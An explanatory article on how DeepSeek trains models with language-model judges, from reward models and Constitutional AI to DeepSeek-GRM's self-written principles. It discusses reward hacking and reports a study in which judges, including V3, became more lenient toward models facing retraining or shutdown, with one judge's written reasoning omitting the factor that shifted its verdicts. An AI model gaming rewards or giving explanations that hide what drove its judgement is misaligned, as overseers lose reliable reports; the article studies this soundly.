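# DeepSeek's use of self-generated principles and critiques as reward signals

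## How language models are trained on judgements of their answers

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models. Since late 2024 it has used language models as judges during training. A judge model assesses one or more answers, and its assessment becomes the reward that the model being trained learns from. In the version DeepSeek published in April 2025, the judge first writes its own criteria, which DeepSeek calls principles, for the question and then critiques the answers against them. It is unclear whether these principles bring their own values into the trained model or mainly help the judge reach the same verdict as a person more often.

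The method uses reinforcement learning. A language model produces text by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy model, or just the policy.

Suppose the policy samples two answers to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". Answer A describes sunlight as a mixture of colours and explains that air scatters the blue part most. Answer B gives the formula for Rayleigh scattering. A judge gives A an 8 and B a 4. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, each score matters only relative to the others in its group. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025)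 gives the formula, which subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so A receives (8 − 6)/2 = +1 and B receives −1. The update makes every token of A slightly more probable after this prompt and every token of B slightly less probable. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the general idea as ordinary training on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by its reward.

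All of this takes the 8 and the 4 as given.

### Scores from rules and scores from preferences

For some tasks, called verifiable tasks, a short program can score the answer. For 17 × 23, the program looks for 391 at the end of the answer, and for code, it runs tests. The question about the sky has no stored solution to compare with, and an answer to it can be correct but still useless to a ten-year-old. Liu and colleagues start from this problem, noting that outside verifiable questions and purpose-built environments, the criteria for a good answer are more varied and there is often no reference answer.

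Developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer, because it is easier to compare answers consistently than to mark each one out of ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that such comparisons could be used to train systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour, and they needed to see less than 1% of what it did.

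OpenAI applied the same approach to a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine sampled answers to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, each with a preference label recording which answer was ranked higher, and trained a reward model to predict these labels. Third, they ran reinforcement learning with the reward model's output as the score. The scheme is attractive because this last step, which used 31,000 prompts, needed no new human labels.

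InstructGPT's reward model was of the scalar kind, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Nobody tells it what the number should be, because the labels contain only comparisons. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. In the form that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, use, the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ is

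$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Dividing through by the numerator shows that only the difference between the two scores matters.

Suppose a partly trained reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82, which means the model predicts an 82% chance that a labeller will choose A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.18, or about 1.70, and training pushes the scores towards each other more than four times as strongly. After many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect the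 labellers' general preferences.

Preference labels do not record why a labeller chose an answer. A labeller may have chosen it for its simplicity, warmth or length, and the label is the same in each case. Labellers also disagree. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The reward model is therefore an imperfect stand-in, and reinforcement learning searches for answers that it scores highly whether or not they are good. Gaining reward through the judge's errors, without answering better, goes by the name of reward hacking. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, demonstrated the effect without any training. They let reward models pick the best of K sampled answers and raised K from 1 to 32. A larger K makes it likelier that the sample contains a correct answer, and likelier too that it contains a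 wrong one that the reward model happens to love. On a set of coding problems, many reward models showed the second effect, with over-optimisation as K grew. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against the same thing in training by subtracting a penalty from the reward,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model from which it started, and $\beta$ sets the strength. An answer that the starting model would almost never have produced has to earn a much higher score to be worth it.

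### Constitutional AI

Human labels are slow to collect, and InstructGPT-style training typically uses tens of thousands of them, too many for anyone to read through and work out what they train a model to do. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tried to replace some of these labels with a page of principles, which they called a constitution and had a language model apply. They used this method only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

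The first stage of training used a model that people had trained only to be helpful, and 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers' script then asked the same model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and the model wrote a critique pointing out the invasion of privacy. The script next asked for a rewrite, and the model produced an answer advising against the idea. The script repeated this critique and revision four times for each prompt. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it helpful.

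The second stage replaced the human labeller with a separate feedback model. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The feedback model received the conversation, one principle and the two answers as options (A) and (B), and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each letter. If it gave "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, the preference label would be 0.75 in favour of A. They mixed one such comparison per prompt with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a scalar reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as before. The policy therefore never received the principles as text at this stage. The principles affected the labels used to train the reward model, and the policy received only that model's numerical score.

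In a variant, the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing an answer. The reasoning usually ended by stating which answer was better, so the model's probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better results when they limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

The researchers wrote all the principles themselves, 16 for revising answers and 16 for comparing them, and say they chose them in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes. They thought a wider group of people should redo this work before anyone relied on it. Under one comparison principle, the better response is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say"; another uses Martin Luther King Jr. and Gandhi as models, and a third counts against answers that are too preachy. Each revision and each comparison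 used only one principle, so the feedback model never had to weigh one against another. The principle was drawn at random regardless of the prompt, so a question about burglary could be paired with the principle about what is suitable for families.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human labels for harm. Part of that gap arose because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an answer that engages with the question over an equally harmless evasion, while the older human labels had rewarded evasion.

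Bai and colleagues also found that using more principles in the revision stage barely changed harmlessness scores. In the comparison stage, drawing from all 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than using one throughout. Rewording principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory answers also seemed to improve the model's behaviour. The last two findings are weak evidence because they are impressions from reading samples, but they suggest that varied principles make the judge steadier and that the wording affects which answers it favours.

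DeepSeek adapted the idea for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, using the model to judge its own answers. Liu and colleagues later criticised fixed constitutions as limited in scope, potentially biased and inflexible, and gave this as a reason for having the reward model generate its own principles.

### Judges that write and judges that only score

A judge that generates principles has to produce text, which a scalar reward model cannot do. Liu and colleagues sort reward models by their output. A scalar model returns a number. A semi-scalar model writes a critique, then returns a number through a separate numerical output like a scalar model's. A generative reward model, or GRM, returns only text, from which a simple program extracts the score or verdict.

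Reward models also differ in how they score answers. A pointwise model gives each answer its own score, whereas a pairwise model picks the better of two. The scoring method can differ from the form of the training data. A Bradley–Terry model learns from pairs but scores pointwise, because once trained it can rate a single answer on its own.

| Reward model | Output | Scoring | Can it rate a lone answer? | Does repeated sampling give new scores? |
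|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | Number | Pointwise | Yes | No |
| PairRM | Number whose sign picks the winner | Pairwise | No | No |
| CLoud | Critique and number | Pointwise | Yes | Hardly |
| LLM-as-a-Judge | Text that names the winner | Pairwise | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Text with a score for each answer | Pointwise | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters because if a judge's opinion varies slightly each time, it can be asked several times and its opinions combined. Asking a scalar model again doesn't help, because it returns the same number for the same answer. CLoud's critiques vary a good deal from sample to sample, but Liu and colleagues found that its final score barely changes. A GRM is also slower than a scalar model of the same size, because it must generate a whole passage instead of doing one quick calculation. Liu and colleagues name this as an obstacle to using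 GRMs at scale in reinforcement learning.

### What the benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks recur in DeepSeek's results.

- Reward Bench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with one answer marked as chosen and one as rejected, and counts how often a reward model scores the chosen one higher.
- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), from Frick and colleagues, has a preference part, with 16,038 pairs labelled by users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and a correctness part, in which the automatic checks of five existing benchmarks decide which answers are right.
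- RMB, from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, covers helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 kinds of situation, partly with pairs and partly with longer lists from which the reward model must pick the best answer.

In each case the score measures agreement with stored labels, and guessing between two answers gives 50%. The labels have quite different origins, so a point gained on one benchmark may not mean the same as a point gained on another. Agreeing with the labels in PPE's correctness part means finding the right answer, which the best reward model that Frick and colleagues tested did 69% of the time. Agreement with RMB is closer to agreement with GPT-4, because Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five "key features" of a good answer for each prompt and then grade the answers against them, a procedure similar to DeepSeek's own. In a sample of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed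 with GPT-4's labels on 75% of the helpfulness comparisons and 78% of the harmlessness ones.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Frick and colleagues trained language models with several reward models and had Chatbot Arena users compare the results. Among the top reward models, a higher score on Reward Bench was associated with a worse policy. Some of the high scores may also be partly due to familiar test material. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on a harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses newly collected human prompts.

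## DeepSeek-V3 as a judge of its own answers

DeepSeek-V3 is a language model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is mostly about architecture and hardware, and discusses judging answers in a few paragraphs.

DeepSeek trained V3 with reinforcement learning after pretraining it and then fine-tuning it on 1.5 million examples. The reinforcement learning prompts covered coding, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering. DeepSeek scored the answers differently depending on whether it had something to check them against. For verifiable tasks, it used rules wherever it could because it considered them resistant to manipulation.

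DeepSeek scored the remaining answers with a reward model trained from fine-tuned checkpoints of V3. When a question had a reference answer that could be phrased in many ways, the reward model decided whether the policy's answer matched it. For creative writing and other questions without a right answer, its only inputs were the question and the policy's answer. Its training data included both the reward and the reasoning that led to it, which DeepSeek says helped reduce reward hacking in specific tasks.

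### Votes as feedback

In a short discussion headed "Self-Rewarding", DeepSeek says that where hard-coded checks were impractical, it took the constitutional AI approach and used "the voting evaluation results of DeepSeek-V3 itself" as feedback. In other words, V3 judged the same answers several times and DeepSeek combined the verdicts.

The passage also mentions "additional constitutional inputs", with which V3 "can optimize towards the constitutional direction". This most likely means that the judge's prompt can include a text about what good answers look like, which changes the verdicts and therefore what the policy learns. The word "can" leaves open whether DeepSeek trained the released model with any such text.

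DeepSeek's evidence that V3 is a competent judge comes from RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model's choice matched the label.

| Judge | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, one judgement | 96.9 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, majority of six | 96.9 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
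| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 96.4 | 79.7 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 88.7 |

Voting moved V3 from just behind Claude to just ahead of it, although DeepSeek reports a voted score only for its own model. The improvement was largest in reasoning, at 4.9 points, and absent in ordinary chat. DeepSeek cites this test as its reason for using voting on open-ended questions, but voting helped most where one answer was correct and the other was wrong.

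### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek did not publish a constitution for V3 or any principles from one. It used six votes on RewardBench but does not say how many it used in training, or what share of training relied on votes. All of V3's post-training took about 5,000 of the total 2.788 million GPU hours. If that figure includes the judging, the judging took a tiny part of the total computing time.

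It is also unclear how DeepSeek used the votes to train the policy. They could have served directly as rewards, or as preference labels for the trained reward model, which then supplied the rewards. The second seems more likely, because DeepSeek's next model worked that way and built on V3's pipeline.

The biggest gap in DeepSeek's account is the lack of any measurement of how much self-rewarding helped. DeepSeek reports "notable alignment effects" and a significant improvement in subjective evaluations, but gives no figures and no comparison with a run that left out self-rewarding. It did run such comparisons for other parts of V3, including its load balancing and its training objective of predicting two tokens at once. V3 scores much higher than its predecessor V2.5 on two benchmarks of open-ended answers judged by GPT-4 Turbo, with 70.0 against 50.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 85.5 against 76.2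 on Arena-Hard. But V3 is also a much larger model with different training data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of self-rewarding.

### The fuller protocol in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is trained to reason at length before answering and starts from the same pretrained base as V3. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how V3 produced preference labels for R1. The team's *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has the same numbers.

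The labels concerned helpfulness. For each user question and pair of candidate answers, V3 received a prompt in the format of Arena-Hard. Under this prompt, the judge has to:

1. write its own answer to the question;
2. compare both candidates with that answer and correct any mistakes in them;
3. consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise, and, where it matters, creative and novel;
4. look for important information that they leave out;
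5. choose one of five verdicts, from "Assistant A is significantly better" through a tie to "Assistant B is significantly better".

These criteria are the same for every question. The prompt includes some definite preferences, for example that asking about an ambiguous request is more helpful than guessing what it means. It has no criterion about harm.

DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair of answers four times, randomly choosing which answer appeared as A. It averaged the four judgements and kept the pair only if the difference in score exceeded 1. DeepSeek doesn't give the numbers behind the five verdicts, but if "significantly better" counts as 2, "slightly better" as 1 and a tie as 0, the filter removes close calls as well as inconsistent judgements. For example, four verdicts of "slightly better" for the same answer average exactly 1, so the pair is removed even though the verdicts agree.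 A pair with verdicts of 2, 2, 1 and 1 for the same answer averages 1.5 and is kept.

This process produced 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions, which came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. DeepSeek kept the chosen and rejected answers comparable in length across the dataset so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to prefer long answers. It then trained a scalar reward model on the pairs. V3's written explanations therefore affected R1 only through the choice of winner in each pair.

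DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for safety on a different kind of data. It collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to "predefined safety guidelines". DeepSeek does not say what the guidelines contain or who applied them. The safety model scores one answer at a time, based on everything R1 wrote, including its reasoning. The helpfulness model scores only the final part addressed to the user, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

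V3 also had a second, simpler job as a judge. When DeepSeek assembled about 600,000 reasoning examples for fine-tuning R1, it gave V3 some of the candidate answers, each with a reference answer, and V3 classified them as correct or incorrect. V3 had no reference answer when it judged helpfulness.

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last round of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. It used rules throughout for mathematics, code and logic. Guo and colleagues add that rewards assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training goes on, and that this problem remains unsolved for tasks such as writing.

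Over this last round, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, but only from 78.1 to 79.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. This is better evidence than DeepSeek gave for V3, because it compares the same model before and after the round. However, the round also used rule-based rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference rewards. Part of the Arena-Hard gain may also come from R1 learning what scores well under that benchmark's judging prompt, since V3 had used the same prompt to label the training pairs.

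### Comparison with the 2022 procedure

The table sets Bai and colleagues' procedure beside DeepSeek's two.

| | Constitutional AI (2022) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task of the model judge | Harmlessness | Open-ended questions | Helpfulness |
| Criteria | 16 published principles, one drawn at random per comparison | Unpublished; possibly "constitutional inputs" | One published prompt for all questions |
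| Judge | A separate feedback model | V3 itself | V3 |
| Judgements per pair | One | Several, number unpublished | Four, in random order |
| Use of the judgements | Labels for a scalar reward model | Unclear | Labels for a scalar reward model |
| Labels for the other goal | Human labels for helpfulness | Not described | Safety labels made under unpublished guidelines |
| Evidence of the effect | Crowdworkers compared the trained models | A statement without figures | Benchmark scores before and after a mixed round |

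DeepSeek clearly kept one feature of Anthropic's 2022 method, the use of a language model's verdict in place of a person's. Its account of V3 does not include the critique and revision stage, in which the 2022 model rewrote its own harmful answers. R1 also nearly reversed the original division of labour, since DeepSeek had a model judge helpfulness and took its safety labels from a separate process. Anthropic meant its principles to state the values that the model should learn, whereas the only criteria DeepSeek published for this period come from a benchmark's judging prompt and describe little beyond what most people would want from any useful answer.

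### Which errors voting removes

The clearest addition to the 2022 procedure is repeated judgement, which helps less if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, and each error is a separate accident. With five votes, the majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

$$0.8^5 + 5(0.8^4)(0.2) + 10(0.8^3)(0.2^2) \approx 0.94$$

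So five votes cut the error rate from 20% to about 6%, and more votes would cut it further.

If the judge always prefers the longer answer, and the longer answer is worse in 20% of pairs, a single vote is right 80% of the time. Every vote is wrong on the same pairs, so a majority of five votes, or of a thousand, is also right 80% of the time.

Most judges will have both problems. If a shared bias makes the judge wrong on 10% of pairs, and the judge is right eight times out of nine on the others, a single vote is right 80% of the time. Five votes raise the accuracy to about 89%, and more votes cannot raise it above 90%.

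The same holds for averaged scores. Suppose each score is off by a constant bias $b$ plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent from one judgement to the next. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ scores is then

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $b = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, the expected squared error is 5 for one judgement, 2 for the average of four and 1.25 for the average of sixteen, and it never falls below 1 however many are averaged.

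Judging by DeepSeek's own figures, V3 seems largely to repeat the same errors from one judgement to the next. With one judgement per pair, V3 was right on 84.3% of the reasoning pairs in Reward Bench. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every pair, a majority vote of six judgements, with ties settled by a coin toss, would have been right about 97% of the time. The actual figure was 89.2%. In the chat category, V3 was wrong on 3.1% of pairs with one judgement. Under the same assumption, six votes would have removed nearly all of those errors, but the score didn't change. Some pairs are harder than others, and voting can't correct the ones V3 gets wrong nearly every time.

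The R1 procedure also does little to protect against V3's factual errors. V3 would probably repeat such an error in its own answer each time, then mark down the correct candidate in all four judgements. The pair would easily pass the filter, which selects for agreement. V3 and R1 are more likely to share these errors because they come from the same pretrained base.

If the answers always appeared in the same order, a judge that tends to favour the first one would favour the same candidate in all four judgements. Shuffling them makes this bias help one candidate in some judgements and the other in the rest. All four random orders will still be the same for about one pair in eight, which DeepSeek could have avoided by showing each order exactly twice. Matching the lengths of chosen and rejected answers is a separate remedy, applied to the dataset after the votes, and both remedies work only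 against biases that someone has already identified.

### Measured biases of V3

Two studies from 2026 measured biases that repeated votes would probably share. Peng (2026), in *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested a way of writing prompts and used V3 to grade the results. V3 and two other Chinese models, Qwen-Max and Kimi, each answered 60 tasks in business, technology and travel under three styles of prompt, for a total of 540 answers. V3 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it served the user's purpose.

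| Model that wrote the answers | Simple prompt | Structured data | Structured prompt in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.93 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.15 | 3.67 | 4.48 |
| Kimi | 3.95 | 3.70 | 4.33 |

Peng interprets the gap as substantial self-serving bias. The gap is weak evidence of bias, because no other judge scored the same answers and V3's answers may have been better. All the prompts were in Chinese, and Peng, the sole author, works for a company whose platform the study used.

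Even if the bias is real, it matters less for self-rewarding than it might seem. When V3 judges only its own answers, it gives them all the same extra credit, and GRPO subtracts the group's average. The high scores are a bigger problem. An average of 5.00 means V3 gave full marks to all 60 of its answers in that condition. If it did this to every answer in a training group, the policy would learn nothing from that group, since GRPO relies on differences in score. A judge that compares answers in pairs, as DeepSeek's did for R1, at least has to look for a difference.

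A larger experiment tested whether a judge's verdict changes when its prompt describes the consequences. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models, including V3, label a fixed set of 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under four conditions, for 18,240 judgements in all. The baseline prompt mentioned no consequences. Each of the other three added one sentence describing a consequence: low scores would lead to the evaluated model's retraining, low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

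V3 shifted most consistently on borderline answers, which contain something harmful but could pass as information. At baseline, it labelled as unsafe 38.7% of the 150 borderline answers to prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. That share fell by 6.0 percentage points with the retraining sentence, by 5.3 with the shutdown sentence and by 7.3 with the release sentence. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter.

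These shifts amount to between 8 and 11 answers out of 150. All three are measured against the same baseline run, so an unusually strict baseline would produce all of them. The pattern was less regular on overtly harmful answers. V3 flagged 86.7% of them at baseline, 4.7 percentage points fewer with the retraining sentence, 5.3 fewer with the release sentence and 2.7 more with the shutdown sentence. Across all judges and types of answer, 58 of 72 comparisons showed more leniency or no change. Including the unchanged comparisons in that count somewhat overstates the trend.

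Voting over repeated verdicts would not have helped, because V3 ran at temperature 0 in this experiment. At that setting a model always picks its most probable next token, so the verdicts would have been much the same each time. Leaving the consequences out of the prompt would have helped, and the prompt DeepSeek published for R1's helpfulness labels does not mention any.

Another of the three judges, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Its largest shift, 9.8 points on the borderline answers, was bigger than any of V3's. A keyword search of its reasoning in 4,560 judgements found no mention of the consequences. Keywords can miss an indirect reference, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any judge that explains itself, because the explanation may leave out something that changed the verdict.

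## How the reward model writes principles and turns them into scores

When V3 compared pairs of answers for R1, it applied the same criteria to every question. DeepSeek-GRM, the reward model Liu and colleagues presented in April 2025, also writes criteria specific to each question. Given a query and one or more answers, it writes a single passage containing weighted principles, a critique of the answers, and a score from 1 to 10 for each answer.

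### A sample judgement

DeepSeek's model card for DeepSeek-GRM-16B, one of two released versions, includes a judgement in this form. The user poses a riddle, "Can you find the the mistake?", and lists the numbers from 1 to 73. The mistake is the repeated "the", and none of the five candidate answers finds it. One claims that 13 is missing, and another claims that the list should continue past 73. The answer DeepSeek marks as best reports no obvious mistake in the numbers.

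The judgement begins with four principles.

| Principle | Weight |
|---|---|
| Riddle interpretation: does the answer grasp what the riddle is after? | 30% |
| Clarity of explanation | 20% |
| Engagement with the user | 10% |
| Correctness of the mistake identified | 40% |

The critique then evaluates each answer in turn. The first answer claims that the mistake involves the number of letters in each line. The critique finds this clear but misdirected. It gives the answer credit for a hint and a follow-up question but rejects the interpretation because the riddle's intent "seems to be numerical, not textual".

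The first answer is wrong, but the reason given for rejecting it is also wrong, because the mistake is in the text. These principles are sensible for a riddle and put most of the weight on correctness, but they are little use to a judge that hasn't solved it. DeepSeek may not have meant this as an example of a good judgement, since the card uses it to demonstrate the meta reward model, which separates good judgements from weak ones.

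### The three equations

Liu and colleagues' equation 1 describes a generative reward model that scores pointwise and has no principles yet:

$$\{S_i\}_{i=1}^{n} = f_{\text{point}}\big(\mathcal{R}, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}\big) = f_{\text{extract}}(C), \qquad \mathcal{R} = C \sim r_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}\big) \tag{1}$$

- $x$ is the query, and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the $n$ answers to it.
- $r_\theta$ is the reward model, with $\theta$ standing for its parameters.
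- The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples its output, so two runs on the same input can give different texts.
- $C$ is the critique the model writes.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward in whatever form the model outputs it. For a generative model that is the critique itself, hence $\mathcal{R} = C$.
- $f_{\text{point}}$ stands for any procedure that turns the output into one score per answer. Here it is $f_{\text{extract}}$, a program that finds the scores in the text.
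- $S_i$ is the score of answer $y_i$, in DeepSeek-GRM a whole number from 1 to 10.

The model takes all $n$ answers together and gives each one its own score, which can depend on the other answers. A decent explanation of why the sky is blue might get an 8 next to a poor one and a 6 next to an excellent one. A Bradley–Terry model would give that explanation the same score in both cases.

Equation 2 adds $m$ principles, $p_1$ to $p_m$, to the input:

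$$\mathcal{R} = C \sim r_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}, \{p_i\}_{i=1}^{m}\big) \tag{2}$$

At this stage the principles come from outside the model. A constitution fits this equation because people write the $p_i$ in advance. DeepSeek-GRM can also work this way. The user writes a list of criteria and puts it where the model's own list would go, and the model then writes the critique. The model card's example, for a question about an Excel formula, assigns 50% to the formula's accuracy, 30% to the clarity of the explanation, 10% to whether the formula fits the user's data, 5% to error handling and 5% to the general criteria in the prompt.

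In equation 3 the model writes the principles as well:

$$\{p_i\}_{i=1}^{m} \sim p_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}\big), \qquad \mathcal{R} = C \sim r_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}, \{p_i\}_{i=1}^{m}\big) \tag{3}$$

The new symbol $p_\theta$ is the function that generates principles. It has the same subscript as $r_\theta$ because one model with one set of parameters performs both functions, in practice within a single output. A language model generates each token based on all the tokens before it, so DeepSeek-GRM bases its critique on its principles, and its scores on both. Since the model now generates the principles instead of receiving them as input, training can also change what they contain.

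The principles in equation 3 depend on the answers as well as the query, so the reward model can give more weight to criteria on which the answers differ. For example, if two explanations of why the sky is blue are both simple enough for a ten-year-old but one gets the physics wrong, the model can put most of the weight on accuracy. However, a model that is already biased towards one answer can write principles that favor it. If it is biased towards the longer answer, it could choose "thoroughness" as a criterion, and nothing in the equation prevents this.

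*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a design that avoids the problem by showing the model that writes the criteria only the instruction, not the answers. Before writing the rubric, the model reasons about what the user wants and how an answer could look relevant but still fail. It is told to keep a criterion only if, among other conditions, quite different good answers could satisfy it and it would remain useful for answers not yet seen. The rubric can therefore include requirements that both answers in a pair happen to meet. A judge looking for differences has little reason to write those down, but they matter if the scores are meant to measure how good an answer is and not just which one is better. The drawback is that a rubric written without seeing the answers may miss the point on which two particular answers differ.

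### What the prompt supplies

The model starts from four general criteria in DeepSeek's prompt, each with four bands of marks, even though its principles are called "self-generated." The prompt also describes the model as "a skilled little expert at scoring responses." Liu and colleagues print the prompt in full, and the model card repeats it.

| General criterion | 9–10 | 6–8 | 3–5 | 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
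| Instruction adherence | Follows all instructions | Follows most, with omissions or misunderstandings | Follows some but misses the main requirements | Follows none |
| Usefulness | Comprehensive and accurate | Some useful information, but lacks detail or accuracy | Little useful information | Irrelevant or incorrect |
| Level of detail | Ample detail on every aspect | Misses some important details | Some detail, but not thorough | Very brief |
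| Relevance | Keeps closely to the question | Some unnecessary information | Much of it strays from the topic | Completely irrelevant |

Each criterion comes with an example. An answer that gives one example when the user wanted three gets 6–8 for adherence, and one that is broadly right but contains factual errors gets 6–8 for usefulness. A conclusion with no explanation gets 1 or 2 for detail, so replying "391" to 17 × 23 would get a low score for detail even though many users would want only the answer.

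The model must refer to these criteria, state "potential other specific criteria" for the query along with their weights, analyse the answers step by step, and give each one an overall score. The prompt defines three points on the scale: 1 for an answer that doesn't meet the criteria at all, 6 for one that meets only some parts, and 10 for a perfect one. It also includes an instruction to be as strict as possible, which may make V3 less likely to give its own answers full marks.

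The model writes the specific criteria, then the analysis, then the scores, each on its own line. Because the scores come last, the criteria and analysis can influence them, though they may not. If the scores came first, the criteria and analysis could only justify scores the model had already given.

It is unclear how much the four general criteria are supposed to count. In the riddle judgement, the weights of the specific principles add up to 100%, which leaves no stated weight for the general criteria. Yet the critique describes the first answer as one that "partially adheres to the instructions", which is close to the prompt's name for the 6–8 band, "Partially Adhered". In other outputs that Liu and colleagues print, the model gives the answers separate marks on the general criteria. The general criteria therefore remain in use whether or not they have a stated weight, and part of every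 judgement rests on standards that DeepSeek wrote.

According to the model card, DeepSeek-GRM tends to write "more concise and fixed principles" for simple queries with few answers, such as two. For complex queries, or four or more answers, its principles become more detailed and flexible and its critiques longer. Much preference data consists of pairs, so the model may often judge such data using something close to a standard checklist.

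### From weights to scores

The code on the model card gets the scores by finding the last set of numbers in a box or in square brackets in the model's text and splitting it at the commas. It ignores the principles, their weights and any marks the model has given along the way. No program uses the weights to compute a weighted average. If the model gives correctness a weight of 40% and then scores as though only friendliness mattered, the code still returns those scores.

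The code also skips any entry in the list that it cannot read as a number and keeps the rest, so "8, n/a, 6" becomes 8 and 6. The card's sample code for adding up scores would then give the third answer's 6 to the second answer.

Liu and colleagues give an example that shows how little the weights determine the scores. The query is a neuroscience revision task with two answers. DeepSeek-GRM writes four principles, weighted 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, and scores the first answer 8 and the second 9. A scalar reward model scores them 0.4665 and 0.3209, ranking the first answer higher.

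Suppose the 8 and the 9 were weighted averages rounded to whole numbers. Marks of 9, 8, 8 and 8 on the four principles would give the first answer

$$0.3(9) + 0.3(8) + 0.2(8) + 0.2(8) = 8.3$$

and marks of 9, 9, 8 and 8 would give the second answer 8.6. After rounding, these are 8 and 9. One extra mark on a single principle would be enough to produce the whole difference. But marks of 8 throughout for the first answer and 9 throughout for the second would produce the same two scores, and so could an overall impression with no arithmetic behind it. The final scores don't show which of these happened.

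The scalar model's preference is weak too. If its scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, the difference of 0.1456 means that it gave the first answer a 54% chance of winning. So the two models disagree about a close pair. One clear advantage of the written judgement here is that a person who doubts the 9 can look for the mistake in the principles and the critique, whereas the scalar model's 0.3209 comes with no reasoning to check.

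Small differences in score can have large effects in training. If GRPO received only these two answers, it would turn the 8 and the 9 into −1 and +1, just as it would scores of 1 and 10. In larger groups, the size of a gap does matter, relative to the spread of the other scores. But with only ten possible scores, rounding can turn a slight preference into a one-point gap or a tie.

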